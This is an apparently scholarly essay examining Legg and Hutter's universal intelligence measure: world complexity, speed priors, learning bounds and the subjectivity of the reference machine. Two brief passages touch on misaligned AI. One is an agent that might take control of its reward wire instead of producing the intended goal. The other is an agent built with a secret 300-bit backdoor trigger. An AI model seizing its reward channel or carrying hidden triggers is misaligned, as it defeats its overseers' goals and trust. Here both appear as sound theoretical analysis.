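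Hutter doesn't estimate how much program length the observer's senses add. The program has to translate the state of some particles into a camera's pixels, for example, and this translation may be long, since cameras aren't part of the laws of physics. An agent that acts also needs its commands translated into changes in the state of particles. The universe program already computes everything that happens, including what the agent's body or circuits do. To turn it into an environment, someone has to separate the agent from the rest of the universe, decide which physical events count as its actions, and let outside commands replace those events.

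Soares argues that an agent cannot, in general, be cleanly separated from its environment. In his "Heating Up" game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes designed to give out only one. The agent can crack the box open and take all ten by reversing a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward therefore depends on how the agent reaches its decision as well as on what it decides, whereas Legg and Hutter's environments respond only to the agent's actions. Counting heat as an action would patch this case, but power consumption, noise and anything else by which a physical agent affects its surroundings would need the same patch. In Soares's view, the framework has no description of any length for these effects.

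The bits needed to describe the reward rule also count towards K. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. Strictly, they say, a separate goal system should interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly, but they include this system in the environment for convenience.

The length of the rule for assigning reward depends on the goal. Soares considers a goal that sounds very objective, which is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Applying this rule to a program for the universe requires finding the atoms in it, but a program based on quantum mechanics contains nothing that corresponds to them exactly. Goals such as money or flourishing human beings are even harder to express in terms of physics. A much shorter rule would be to give as reward whatever number appears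 on a certain wire, but the best policy might then be to take control of the wire rather than to produce the diamonds or money that people wanted.

### Chance, people and history

The additions so far are small compared with 16,000 bits, except perhaps those for the sensors and the goal. The random events on Hutter's list could add far more bits. According to quantum theory as most physicists understand it, the laws and initial conditions determine only the probability of each outcome.

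In one respect this is not a problem for Υ, because Legg and Hutter's environments are rules for probabilities, and a program for such a rule need not list the outcomes. But a program that states only the laws and the initial conditions gives a probability distribution over possible histories. The star with the Sun's number would be a different star in each history, and hardly any of the histories would contain the English language, the dollar or the people the agent has to deal with. An agent's value in that environment would be its average reward over all these histories, whereas real-world capability means getting results in the physical and social world as it is.

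A description of the actual world therefore has to record how the draws came out, at least where they affect the agent. An outcome with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to record. Hutter says this adds "huge" constants to the length of otherwise elegant theories.

Human genetics shows how quickly the bits accumulate. Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, so even ignoring the shuffling inside chromosomes, a child gets one of 2⁴⁶ possible combinations, which takes 46 bits to record. For eight billion people that comes to about 370 billion bits, more than twenty million times Hutter's lower figure for the laws of physics. Only a minority of those people will matter to a particular agent, including the ones it works for, trades with or tries to persuade.

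Culture is also full of facts that could easily have been otherwise, such as which sounds mean "water" or which side of the road people drive on. Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English text well enough to compress it to about one bit per character. At that rate, a 100-million-character extract from Wikipedia, a standard test for compression programs, would take about 100 million bits. This assumes a reader who already knows English and a good deal about the world, so a description that started from nothing would need more. Compression gives only an upper limit on K, and an unknown short program might generate the whole text, but there is no reason to expect one. An environment where the agent can consult that extract must either contain those bits or leave the text to chance.

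Schmidhuber rejects the premise that any of this is random. He suggests that a short program, a pseudorandom generator, produces every apparently random event, much as a short program produces the irregular-looking digits of π. If so, the history of the world needs no description beyond its laws and this generator, and the actual world might need little more than Hutter's 16,000 bits plus the agent's address, sensors and reward. Schmidhuber predicts that physicists could find hidden patterns in, for example, the timing of radioactive decays. He concedes that there is no evidence of such patterns, and thinks this may be because nobody has looked systematically. The K of our world could therefore be anywhere from tens of thousands of bits to hundreds of billions, depending on whether apparently random events are truly random, which is an open question in physics. Even at the low end of that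 range, our world is not a simple environment by the standards of Υ.

Hutter argues that the world is about as simple as it could be, given what we have seen. He assumes that every computable universe exists and that every program up to some great length L is equally likely to be the one we live in. If the shortest program that fits our observations has l bits, adding unread bits to its end gives about 2ᴸ⁻ˡ versions that fit equally well. A program ten bits longer has about a thousandth as many versions. Hutter infers that we most probably live in the simplest universe that fits our observations. Dominitz and Manski would presumably ask why all programs should be equally likely. Even if they are, the argument only compares universes that fit our observations, and all of those universes must account for the encyclopedia.

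### Do similar worlds add up?

A defender of Υ could reply that the weight of one exact world is irrelevant, because "the real world" refers to a large family of environments that share the same physics but differ in their cities, employers, sensors, rewards and luck. An agent that copes with one of them can probably cope with many, so the whole family's weight should count in its favour.

Adding up the weights of the family's members gives a total that depends mainly on the length of the structure they share. The bits in which they differ largely stop mattering, for the same reason that all million-bit environments together weigh far more than any one of them. If the shared structure is the laws of physics, the family weighs around 2⁻¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ on Hutter's lower estimate, far more than the 2⁻¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ or so of one world complete with its encyclopedia. Both weights are still negligible beside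 the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of a 100-bit environment.

A wider family of universes can have a much shorter description. Schmidhuber points out that a very short program can run all computable universes in turn, although the shortest program for most of them individually is very long. Our world doesn't share in the weight of this short program, because the program doesn't pick out any one universe. As with the string of counting numbers, picking out ours takes the bits that the list saved. An agent placed at random in the list would earn the average reward over all universes, most of them nothing like ours.

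The family reply works best between these extremes, for worlds that resemble ours only in general ways. Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a grid, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Eighteen bits are enough to specify any rule of this type. Yet in the Game of Life effects spread at a limited speed, some patterns persist while others decay, and enthusiasts have built working computers and self-copying patterns. An ability that helps wherever causes are local and objects persist could therefore affect Υ noticeably, and it would also be useful in our world.

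The reply works better for some abilities than for others. Remembering where things are, or repeating an action that worked, is useful in a great many worlds with short descriptions. Knowing how silicon behaves, or what would make a bank manager suspicious, is useful only in worlds that contain silicon or bank managers. An agent might acquire such knowledge through experience, but that depends on how well it learns.

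### Charging for running time

The discussion so far puts no limit on how long a program can run. No computer can calculate K, because there is no general way to tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually produce the right output. For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. They find this intuitive, since people would not usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run.

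One candidate is Kt, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced and which at least one intelligence test has used. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}.$$

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to produce x. Doubling the running time raises the complexity as much as adding one bit to the program.

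Schmidhuber's "speed prior" applies the same idea to probabilities. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes with limited resources and so uses the fastest method, which gives less time to longer programs. He argues that an observer in one of these universes should expect to be in one that is quick to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant in which a program's weight is

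$$\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

They also show that Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to counting the program's length twice, using 2⁻²|ᵖ| instead of 2⁻|ᵖ|. Under that version, the laws of physics would count as at least 32,000 bits instead of 16,000.

The effect of the time charge varies a great deal from case to case.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Bits added for time |
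|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state Turing machine | 46 | 47 million | 25 |
| Go opponent that searches all positions | 2,000 (assumed) | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 566 |
| Our universe, simulated efficiently | 16,000 | 4 × 10¹²¹ | 404 |
| Our universe, if each particle doubles the time | 16,000 | about 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ | about 10⁸⁰ |

The third row uses a physical limit that Schmidhuber cites, at most 10⁵¹ operations per second for each kilogram of matter. The visible universe contains very roughly 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter and is about 14 billion years old. If one step of the program corresponds to one physical operation, the simulation takes at most about 4 × 10¹²¹ steps. Its running time then adds at most about 404 bits, which is small compared with the length of the laws. But the best general methods for simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer take exponentially more time as the number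 of particles grows. If no better method exists and the reference machine is an ordinary computer, running time adds about one bit for every particle, and our universe is far more complex than the genetic record of everyone alive.

Some hard tasks keep most of their weight under a time penalty, such as finding a proof or inverting a hash, because the environment can check the answer quickly even if the agent needs a very long time to find it. An environment that runs Rule 110 for a trillion steps before presenting its question is penalised by at least 40 bits, which cuts its weight to about a trillionth. Go keeps most of its weight if the opponent is weak and moves fast, but not if it plays perfectly by searching every position. The time penalty therefore reduces the weight of environments that do a lot of computing themselves, such as a world full of evolved organisms, thinking people and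 other machines.

The speed prior also undermines the family reply. Under K, a family of long-running worlds could have substantial weight if its members shared a short enough description. The speed prior rules this out, whatever the members share. If every member takes at least t steps, the time penalty divides the weight of each by at least t. Their weights totaled at most 1 before the penalty, so they now total at most 1/t. Filan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for strings: the strings that no program can produce within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Worlds that take a trillion steps or more therefore get at most a trillionth of the available weight between them, and worlds that take as many steps as our universe might get less than 10⁻¹²¹.

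These results are about predicting sequences. Applying them to agents also requires choosing which computation time lowers an environment's weight. If it is the time for the whole run, an environment loses weight merely for lasting longer. Schmidhuber accepts a similar consequence for the universe, which on his assumptions has at most a 2⁻ⁿ chance of lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far. A test could instead use the time the environment takes to produce each response. Long games would then keep their weight, and only environments that respond slowly would lose it.

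Speed priors work better as starting beliefs for a learner than one might expect from these numbers. If a sequence has no random element and a program can compute it in time polynomial in its length, then the errors of a predictor using the variant from Filan and colleagues grow only logarithmically with that length. The learner can thus overcome a large initial bias against the true program. As with the simplicity weight, this doesn't correct the bias in a score that grades agents by fixed weights. The speed prior is also impractical as it stands. Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute their variant in polynomial time, and their method takes doubly exponential time.

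A practical test is more likely to set a hard limit, leaving out any environment that takes more than t steps to respond. Soares describes what happens to a predictor that considers only environments within such a limit. The predictor needs more than t steps per turn just to run them all. The real universe runs the predictor, so it also needs more than t steps, and the predictor assigns it a probability of zero. A test with the same limit would leave out every world that contains a machine as slow and thorough as the agent being tested.

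## What a high score guarantees in a complex environment

On any of these estimates, our world has a negligible weight in Υ. A high score could still be evidence that an agent would perform well here, if no agent could reach that score without abilities that also work in our world. Legg and Hutter suggest this when they write that, if Υ is very high, the equation implies that the agent performs well in most simple environments and "reasonably well in many complex ones also". They don't specify how high the score has to be or which complex environments they mean, but the definition is exact enough to work out how much of the claim follows from it.

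### How far the guarantee reaches

Every environment μ has a best possible result, V*(μ), and an agent's shortfall there is the difference between that result and its own value. Multiply each shortfall by the environment's simplicity weight, add up the products, and call the total D:

$$D = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\bigl[V^*(\mu) - V(\pi,\mu)\bigr]$$

The higher an agent's Υ, the lower its D. No shortfall is negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum. Dividing by the weight then gives

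$$V^*(\mu) - V(\pi,\mu) \le D \times 2^{K(\mu)}.$$

This guarantee covers every computable environment and follows from the definition of Υ alone, but the limit it puts on an agent's shortfall doubles with each added bit of complexity. Suppose D is 0.01. In an environment of 3 bits, the shortfall is at most 0.08, so the agent gets nearly all the available reward. At 6 bits the limit is 0.64. At 7 bits it is 1.28, which rules out nothing, because a shortfall can never exceed 1. In general, the guarantee is empty once K(μ) reaches log₂(1/D), and an agent must halve its D to extend the guarantee by one bit.

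| Weighted shortfall D | The guarantee is empty from |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 bits |
| 0.000001 | 20 bits |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 100 bits |
| 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁶ | about 16,000 bits |

The last row is Hutter's lower estimate for the laws of physics, without the agent's address, its sensors or its goal.

An agent can't reach the lower rows just by getting better and better. Suppose the reference machine has two 5-bit environments that open with the same observation. One pays the full reward of 1 if the agent's first action is "left" and nothing otherwise, and the other does the same for "right". An agent that goes left with probability p has a shortfall of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. Each has a weight of 1/32, so between them they add

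$$\frac{1-p}{32} + \frac{p}{32} = \frac{1}{32}$$

to D, whatever p is. On this machine no agent can get D below about 0.031, not even AIXI, and the guarantee is empty for every environment of 5 bits or more. Even the 0.01 in the first row is out of reach.

A different reference machine might need 50 bits to describe such a pair. D could then be much smaller, but never below 2⁻⁵⁰, so the guarantee would still be empty for environments of 50 bits or more. On any machine, the guarantee can't cover environments more complex than the simplest two that disagree about an opening move, and it is hard to think of anything much simpler than those. The games of guessing a secret sequence increase D further. In each game, some agent happens to recite the right digits and gets a perfect result, but every agent averages half the reward over all the sequences, so the games together add about half their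 combined weight to D.

Comparing an agent's score with AIXI's instead of with a perfect score still doesn't show how the agent does in each environment. An agent that always opens with "left" and one that always opens with "right" earn the same total from the 5-bit pair, so either could match AIXI's total there, but they get opposite results in each environment.

A low D limits the combined weight of the environments in which the agent does badly. If D is 0.05, the environments in which it falls short by a half or more have a combined weight of at most 0.1, because any more would by itself put D above 0.05. Legg and Hutter are therefore right about "most simple environments" if "most" means most of the weight and the reference machine allows a D that small.

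The other half of their claim, that an agent with a high Υ performs well in many complex environments, is weaker. Infinitely many complex environments give the full reward whatever the agent does, so every agent, even one that does nothing, performs well in many complex environments. The claim is interesting only if it is about complex environments in which success takes some ability, and the equation doesn't imply that an agent with a high Υ succeeds in any particular one of these.

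### A strong agent with one exception

No argument, even one cleverer than this inequality, can show from a high score alone that an agent will succeed in the real world. One example is enough to prove this.

For any strong agent, we can define a second agent that behaves exactly like the first unless its observations begin with a particular 300-bit string. The string has no pattern and contains about as much data as 37 characters of text. If the observations do begin with it, the second agent acts at random from then on.

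The second agent can lose reward only in plays that open with the string. If we draw an environment at random, with probability proportional to its simplicity weight, and let the strong agent play in it, the agent's observations could open with any of 2³⁰⁰ strings. The probabilities of these openings add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. At most one string in a thousand can have a probability more than a thousand times that. For all the others, the exception lowers Υ by less than 10⁻⁸⁷.

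Suppose the string is what the agent's camera delivers in the first instant after someone switches the agent on in a certain laboratory. The agent will then behave randomly for ever. It won't plan, persuade anyone or earn money, although its Υ agrees with the strong agent's to more than eighty decimal places. Demanding a higher score wouldn't exclude such agents, because a longer string reduces the loss in Υ even further. For any pass mark below the exact maximum, some agent passes but is useless in the world as it is, so passing doesn't entail any real-world capability.

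One objection is that an ordinary learning method would never produce such an agent. Training changes a program according to the rewards it earns, so it doesn't push the program to single out a string that never appears in training. The exception also adds about 300 bits to the program without earning any reward. Someone would have to add it deliberately, as security researchers do when they train a neural network to misbehave at a secret trigger.

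This reply seems right, so the example has no bearing on whether high-scoring agents *usually* have real-world capabilities. But the reply appeals to how an agent came about, which Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out of Υ. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided that it succeeds in a wide range of environments. By the same standard, the agent with the exception is as intelligent as the original, to within 10⁻⁸⁷. Anyone who excludes it because of how agents normally learn has added a bridge premise.

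The reply also covers less than it seems to. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an arbitrary exception, but it can easily leave out an ability without anyone intending it. A program that learned short patterns superbly but never learned grammar would have only a slightly lower Υ, because an ability that is useful only in environments with complicated structure adds almost nothing to the score.

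### What a learner can make up for

The simplicity weight looks much less damaging for an agent that learns, because 2⁻ᴷ⁽μ⁾ is then only the agent's starting assumption about which environment it is in, and experience can overturn it.

Suppose the true environment takes 16,000 bits to describe, so the agent initially gives it a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁶, while a simpler rival has nearly all the probability. Each time the agent observes something that was certain under the true environment but had a probability of one half under the rival, the rival's probability halves relative to the true environment's. After 16,000 such observations the two are equally probable, and after another ten the true environment is about a thousand times more probable. The weight shrinks exponentially with the length of a program, but the odds in favor of the true environment grow exponentially with the number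 of these observations, so the number needed grows only in proportion to the length.

When the environment involves no chance, this limits the number of mistakes a predictor can make. A predictor that starts from the simplicity weights always gives the actual sequence of observations a total probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ⁽μ⁾, however long the sequence gets, because the true program alone contributes that much. The total is also the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each actual bit in turn, so it at least halves every time the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of a half or less. This can happen at most K(μ) times, even if the sequence never ends.

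Solomonoff proved a version for environments that do involve chance, which Hutter states in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) for sequences of 0s and 1s. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the predictor gives to a 0 and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is at most

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) \approx 0.35 \times K(\mu),$$

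plus a constant that doesn't depend on the environment. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a figure twice as large, because it adds up the errors for both symbols.)

A biased coin makes a good small example. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Leaving the constant aside, the total squared error is at most about 7. A forecast of 50 per cent for this coin has an error of 0.1, which is 0.01 when squared. The predictor can therefore expect to be that far out no more than about 700 times, in an unending series of tosses. In a world of 16,000 bits the total is at most about 5,500, so the predictor can expect to be wrong by a half or more at most about 22,000 times. A video camera delivers millions of bits a second. (These errors need not all come early, though. The bound limits their total, and a predictor that has done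 well for years may still have some left to make.)

Hutter also limits what the errors can cost. Suppose that each prediction leads to a decision that loses between 0 and 1, and that someone who knew the true probabilities would lose L in total. The universal predictor then loses at most

$$2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L \cdot \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}$$

more than that. Take the 16,000-bit world again, and a billion decisions on which the informed person loses 0.1 on average. The universal predictor loses at most about 0.102 on average. Hutter considers the problem of sequence prediction solved, if one ignores the computing time.

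This is a serious answer to the objection that Υ neglects the real world. An agent can start out almost certain that it is in a much simpler world and still end up predicting ours nearly as well as anyone could. However, the true environment has to be among the hypotheses the predictor considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition a "grain of truth" and describes it as hard to secure. More importantly, the bound applies to a particular method of learning, which AIXI uses, while Υ measures only how well an agent does. A copy of AIXI with a 300-bit exception has almost exactly the same score, but once it sees the string that triggers the exception, nothing it learns affects what it does. To apply Solomonoff's bound to a high-scoring machine, we would have to know that it learns by something like AIXI's method.

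### From prediction to action

Even an agent that learns in this way may not succeed. Hutter warns that bounds like the one on losses can hold "for no active agent". The two 5-bit environments show why. Despite their low complexity, any agent that always makes the same first move does as badly as possible in one of them, because by the time it finds out that the move was wrong, it can no longer earn any reward. Prediction is easier because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only what follows from the action it took.

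Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but not, in general, the value of actions it does not take. Similarly, someone who has lunch at the same café every day may learn to predict its lunches perfectly without learning whether the restaurant next door is far better.

Some mistakes also end the learning. In the game with the twenty banknotes, a player expects to receive the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots him instead. That single wrong prediction is well within Solomonoff's bound, which counts errors regardless of how much harm each one does.

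Legg and Hutter point to a theorem that seems to address these worries. By their account, AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general-purpose agent could do so. Their examples include ergodic Markov decision processes, in which, roughly speaking, an agent can always return to any earlier situation, so no mistake is permanent. But the theorem is about an agent that considers only a limited class of environments, chosen so that a single policy eventually does well in all of them. No policy does this for the class of all computable environments, because some pairs of environments reward opposite and irreversible first moves. Leike and Hutter conclude that, without further assumptions about the reference machine, we can't even claim that AIXI succeeds in every ergodic Markov decision process.

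Hutter had hoped for a weaker guarantee that would still hold in every environment. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it does about as well as any agent could from the situation it is in. Earlier mistakes don't count against it, even if they permanently limit what it can achieve. Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets a weak version of this standard, which lets an agent keep experimenting forever as long as it does so less and less often. In 2010 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved him wrong. As *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) explains, Orseau showed that no agent that starts from fixed probabilities and only updates them can meet even the weak standard in all computable environments. His proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

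A simplified case shows how this can happen. An agent has two levers. The first has always given a reward of 0.5 a round, and the second gave nothing the few times the agent tried it. The agent now thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that the second lever has started to give 1 a round, and it looks about 20 rounds ahead. If it tries the second lever and the lever works, it gains an extra 0.5 in each of those rounds, a total of 10. If the lever still gives nothing, the agent loses 0.5. The expected gain from trying is 0.04 × 10, or 0.4, and the expected loss is 0.96 × 0.5, or 0.48. The agent therefore stays with the first lever, so it gets no new evidence about the second and its 4 per cent estimate never changes. If the second lever has started to work, the agent will for ever get only half the reward it could. A more patient agent would keep trying the second lever for longer.

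Adding an exploration component is the natural remedy, and Leike and Hutter agree that it would reduce the problem. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that weakly optimal agents exist for deterministic computable environments, at least for some ways of discounting future rewards. However, none of these agents is computable. For every reasonable way of discounting, no agent meets the strong version of the standard, which requires the long-run shortfall to disappear completely.

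Exploration also increases the danger of fatal mistakes. An agent that must try everything will eventually try whatever can kill it. A mushroom picker who refuses to sample an unfamiliar species fails this test of optimality, but is right to refuse. Orseau's result therefore shows that an agent with the highest possible Υ can permanently miss a large opportunity in a particular world because of a few discouraging early experiences, not that AIXI behaves stupidly. How much the agent misses depends on its starting weights. According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI never entirely loses the bias these weights introduce, and that bias can do great damage with an unlucky choice of reference machine.

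The last difficulty comes from Legg and Hutter's decision to cap the total reward at 1. A learner may need a long time to understand a complex environment, and by then, as in the Two Coins Game with halving payments, the environment may have paid out nearly everything. Here is what remains after 16,000 rounds, the time that a learner might need in a 16,000-bit world if it got one bit of evidence per round:

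| Payment schedule | Share of the reward left after 16,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Each payment is half the one before | about 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁶ |
| Each payment is 5 per cent smaller | about 4 × 10⁻³⁵⁷ |
| The payment in round k is proportional to 1/k² | about 0.004 per cent |
| Each payment is 0.01 per cent smaller | about 20 per cent |

On the first schedule, the learner ends up competing for a share of the reward no bigger than the weight it originally gave to the true environment. The table's figures are pessimistic in one respect, since an agent with a camera can take in far more than 16,000 bits per round. But a camera only helps with what the agent can see. The agent generally has to take an action to learn its effects, and it can take only one action per round.

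### What an agent already knows

These problems are worst for an agent that starts with no knowledge. A person starting a new job already has some, and so does a trained AI model. The theory can account for this with conditional complexity, K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can also read y. Access to y can make x enormously easier to describe, and never more than slightly harder, because the program can ignore y. The 100-million-character extract from Wikipedia has a complexity of perhaps 100 million bits by itself, but a program that can read a copy of the extract can reproduce it while being only a handful of bits long.

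*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) suggests making the measure reflect knowledge of the world by replacing K(μ) with K(μ | B), where B is a body of background knowledge such as Wikipedia.

Suppose an environment quizzes the agent about the extract, and the program for the quiz takes 1,000 bits once the extract is available. The bound on total squared error is about 35 million for a predictor that starts from nothing and about 350 for one whose starting weights already take the extract into account. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* examines the related question of how many errors a predictor still has to make after watching a sequence for some time.

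The score changes much less. The weight of the quiz rises from about 2⁻¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still only about 10⁻³⁰¹. Some environments gain more. One that rewards the agent for predicting the extract bit by bit might need only about 30 bits, which would give it a weight of about a billionth. But the encyclopedia doesn't make the two 5-bit environments noticeably more complex, so they still set a similar lower bound on D, and a high score still guarantees nothing about environments more complex than a few bits.

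Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to current AI in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote. They point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is an untrained network together with its training procedure, rather than a trained large language model. A fair test would score both over a whole lifetime of learning. A fair test of a trained model would compare it with AIXI after AIXI has received the same training data. They accept that a more specialised method, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks, but say that AIXI must eventually do better as the set grows broader, provided it has received all the data.

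Υ could miss much of a trained model's ability. Two machines with the same excellent learning method, one that has read a library and one that has read nothing, would differ enormously in what they could do on their first day in an office. Their scores might hardly differ, because what is in the library is useful only in environments that resemble our world. A machine with a modest score could also have great practical ability. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people have a particularly high Υ compared with some machine learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing what the human senses deliver.

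Data gathered in advance also eases the problems of acting. Books record the results of other people's actions, including fatal ones, and an agent can read them before it has to act. With a field guide, for example, it can learn which mushrooms are poisonous without tasting them. But records of other people's actions don't always show what would happen if the agent acted. Genewein and colleagues note in passing that, for causal reasons, observing from the outside can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. Suppose that doctors give a powerful drug mainly to their sickest patients. In the hospital's records, patients who received the drug die more often than those who did not, and a model trained on the records will correctly predict that the next patient to get it is in more danger than average. An agent that has to decide who gets the drug needs to know whether the drug helps. If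 the records leave out how ill the patients were to begin with, the agent can't work that out from them, however many it reads. It would have to give the drug to some patients and not to others, and compare the results.

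## Other ways of weighting environments

Adding an encyclopedia to the definition leaves most of the weight on the same environments. Several researchers have proposed larger changes, including a different reference machine and a way of comparing agents without weights.

### A machine with the Earth built in

Legg and Hutter's definition accepts any universal computer as its reference machine. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Hibbard proved that for any environment, there is a machine that gives it a weight of one half and gives all the others together almost nothing. The choice of machine can therefore turn Υ into a test of almost any single task.

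Suppose the chosen environment is a detailed simulation of the Earth in which the agent has some job to do. The new machine runs this simulation if its program is the single digit 1. If the program begins with twenty-one 0s, the machine skips them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. All other programs do nothing. The simulation then has a K of 1 and a simplicity weight of 1/2, while all other environments together have a weight of less than a millionth. An agent's Υ is therefore within a millionth of half its value in the simulation.

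The objection about simple environments does not apply on this machine. The guarantee about shortfalls also becomes useful, because an agent with a weighted shortfall D of 0.01 falls at most 0.02 below the best possible result on the Earth.

The limit on how far a change of machine can change K still holds, but here the translating program has to contain the Earth. If U is an ordinary machine and U′ is the new one, then for every environment μ

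$$K_U(\mu) \le K_{U'}(\mu) + K_U(U') + c,$$

where $K_U(U')$ is the length of the shortest program that makes U behave like U′, and c is a small constant. A new machine can therefore shorten the description of an environment by no more than about the length of its own description. If the world with its encyclopedia takes 100 million bits on U, a machine that cuts this to one bit must itself take about 100 million bits to describe, and someone has to supply them.

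### Machines on which doing nothing is intelligent

If the definition allows a machine that favours the Earth, it also allows machines that favour any other environment. Leike and Hutter worked out how bad the consequences can be. Their version of Υ allows an environment to give a reward of up to 1 in every round and discounts later rewards on a fixed schedule.

Leike and Hutter describe a machine that gives every agent the same score, and they call the resulting weighting the indifference prior. Suppose an agent acts for 100 rounds and can go left or right in each. Every program on this machine begins with 100 extra bits, one for each round, and the machine swaps left and right only in rounds where the bit is 1. Each ordinary program therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ versions of equal weight. In any round, half of the versions swap the action, so going left and going right have the same expected reward.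 AIXI, a random agent and an agent that always goes left all get exactly the same score.

They consider the machine unnatural because its shortest program is more than 100 bits long and a longer-lived agent would need a new version of it. But describing the machine takes little more than a description of an ordinary machine and the number 100, so Legg and Hutter's preferred safeguard, a limit on the complexity of the reference machine, would not exclude it.

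The other construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow any policy that a computer can carry out. To make AIXI do nothing, for example, the new weighting combines the ordinary mixture of all environments with one threatening environment that has 100 times as much weight. The threatening environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, the reward is 0 forever.

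An AIXI that starts with these weights cannot correct them by learning. While it does nothing, the threat and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of the threat. If it acts, it has a slightly under 1 per cent chance of being in an ordinary environment, so the expected reward of acting is below 0.01 even if that environment gives the maximum reward forever. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing nothing, and it will keep predicting its observations very well.

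Leike and Hutter consider a stricter safeguard, requiring that the new machine and an ordinary one can each imitate the other with a short program. They object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine. Their calculations also suggest that a dogmatic machine could pass. It needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine, and the ordinary machine can imitate it with a short program if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

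AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when graded on another. For any reference machine there is a worst possible agent, which minimises reward where AIXI maximises it. A computable agent can come close to the worst score by looking up its opening moves in a table, because late rewards count for so little. A suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow the computable agent's policy.

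It is even easier to rig the scoring against AIXI. Suppose an environment gives no reward forever if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward forever if it is any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Under that weighting, AIXI and every other agent that always starts with the same action score at most 0.001, while every agent that always starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

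Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some machine. On a machine with the dogmatic prior for doing nothing, AIXI itself does nothing for as long as its actions could noticeably affect its score, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost as high as the best possible agent.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Υ is subjective and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a machine. Nobody would choose these machines, but the theory has no way to tell which machines are reasonable. Markus Müller (not the philosopher who wrote with Cannon) tried to find one in 2010. Roughly, he imagined hopping at random from one universal machine to another, favoring machines that the current one could simulate with a shorter program. If the hops settled into a stable pattern, the machines visited most often would count as natural.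 Leike and Hutter report that no such pattern exists. Anyone who prefers the Earth machine to the idle one is therefore relying on knowledge of the world that the definition doesn't contain.

### An ordinary programming language

Hibbard's own proposed remedy was to constrain the machine by basing it on an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and by using numbers instead of arbitrary symbols for actions and observations. People describe the physical world largely with numerical variables, and their best predictions of it come from numerical programs. Short programs that mix arithmetic with "if" statements also tend to respond smoothly to small changes in an agent's actions, so an agent can learn from situations that are similar but not identical to the present one, as people do.

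This shifts the weights toward environments with something like physics in them, but only slightly. If the program that runs the language is a million bits long, then by the inequality above, no environment's description can become more than about a million bits shorter. That might remove all of Hutter's 16,000 bits for the laws of physics, if the language's designers happened to include the right mathematics. A description of the world that includes the 100-million-bit encyclopedia would still need about 99 million bits.

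Hibbard (2008), in the extended version of *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, also questions the preference for short programs. Occam's razor favours short programs when a learner is trying to explain its observations, but the programs in Υ are used to test the agent. Hibbard argues that longer programs make harder tests, so perhaps they should count for more. Reviewers of the 2009 version discouraged him from including this point. He acknowledges that the weights have to shrink eventually if there are infinitely many environments.

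He avoids this by making the number of environments finite. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits, which would make it a machine with a finite number of possible states. A measure could include only environments between a lower and an upper size limit. The lower limit would stop a few tiny environments from dominating, and within the limits larger environments could have more weight than smaller ones. Larger environments could also give rewards over a longer period, so that agents would have time to learn them.

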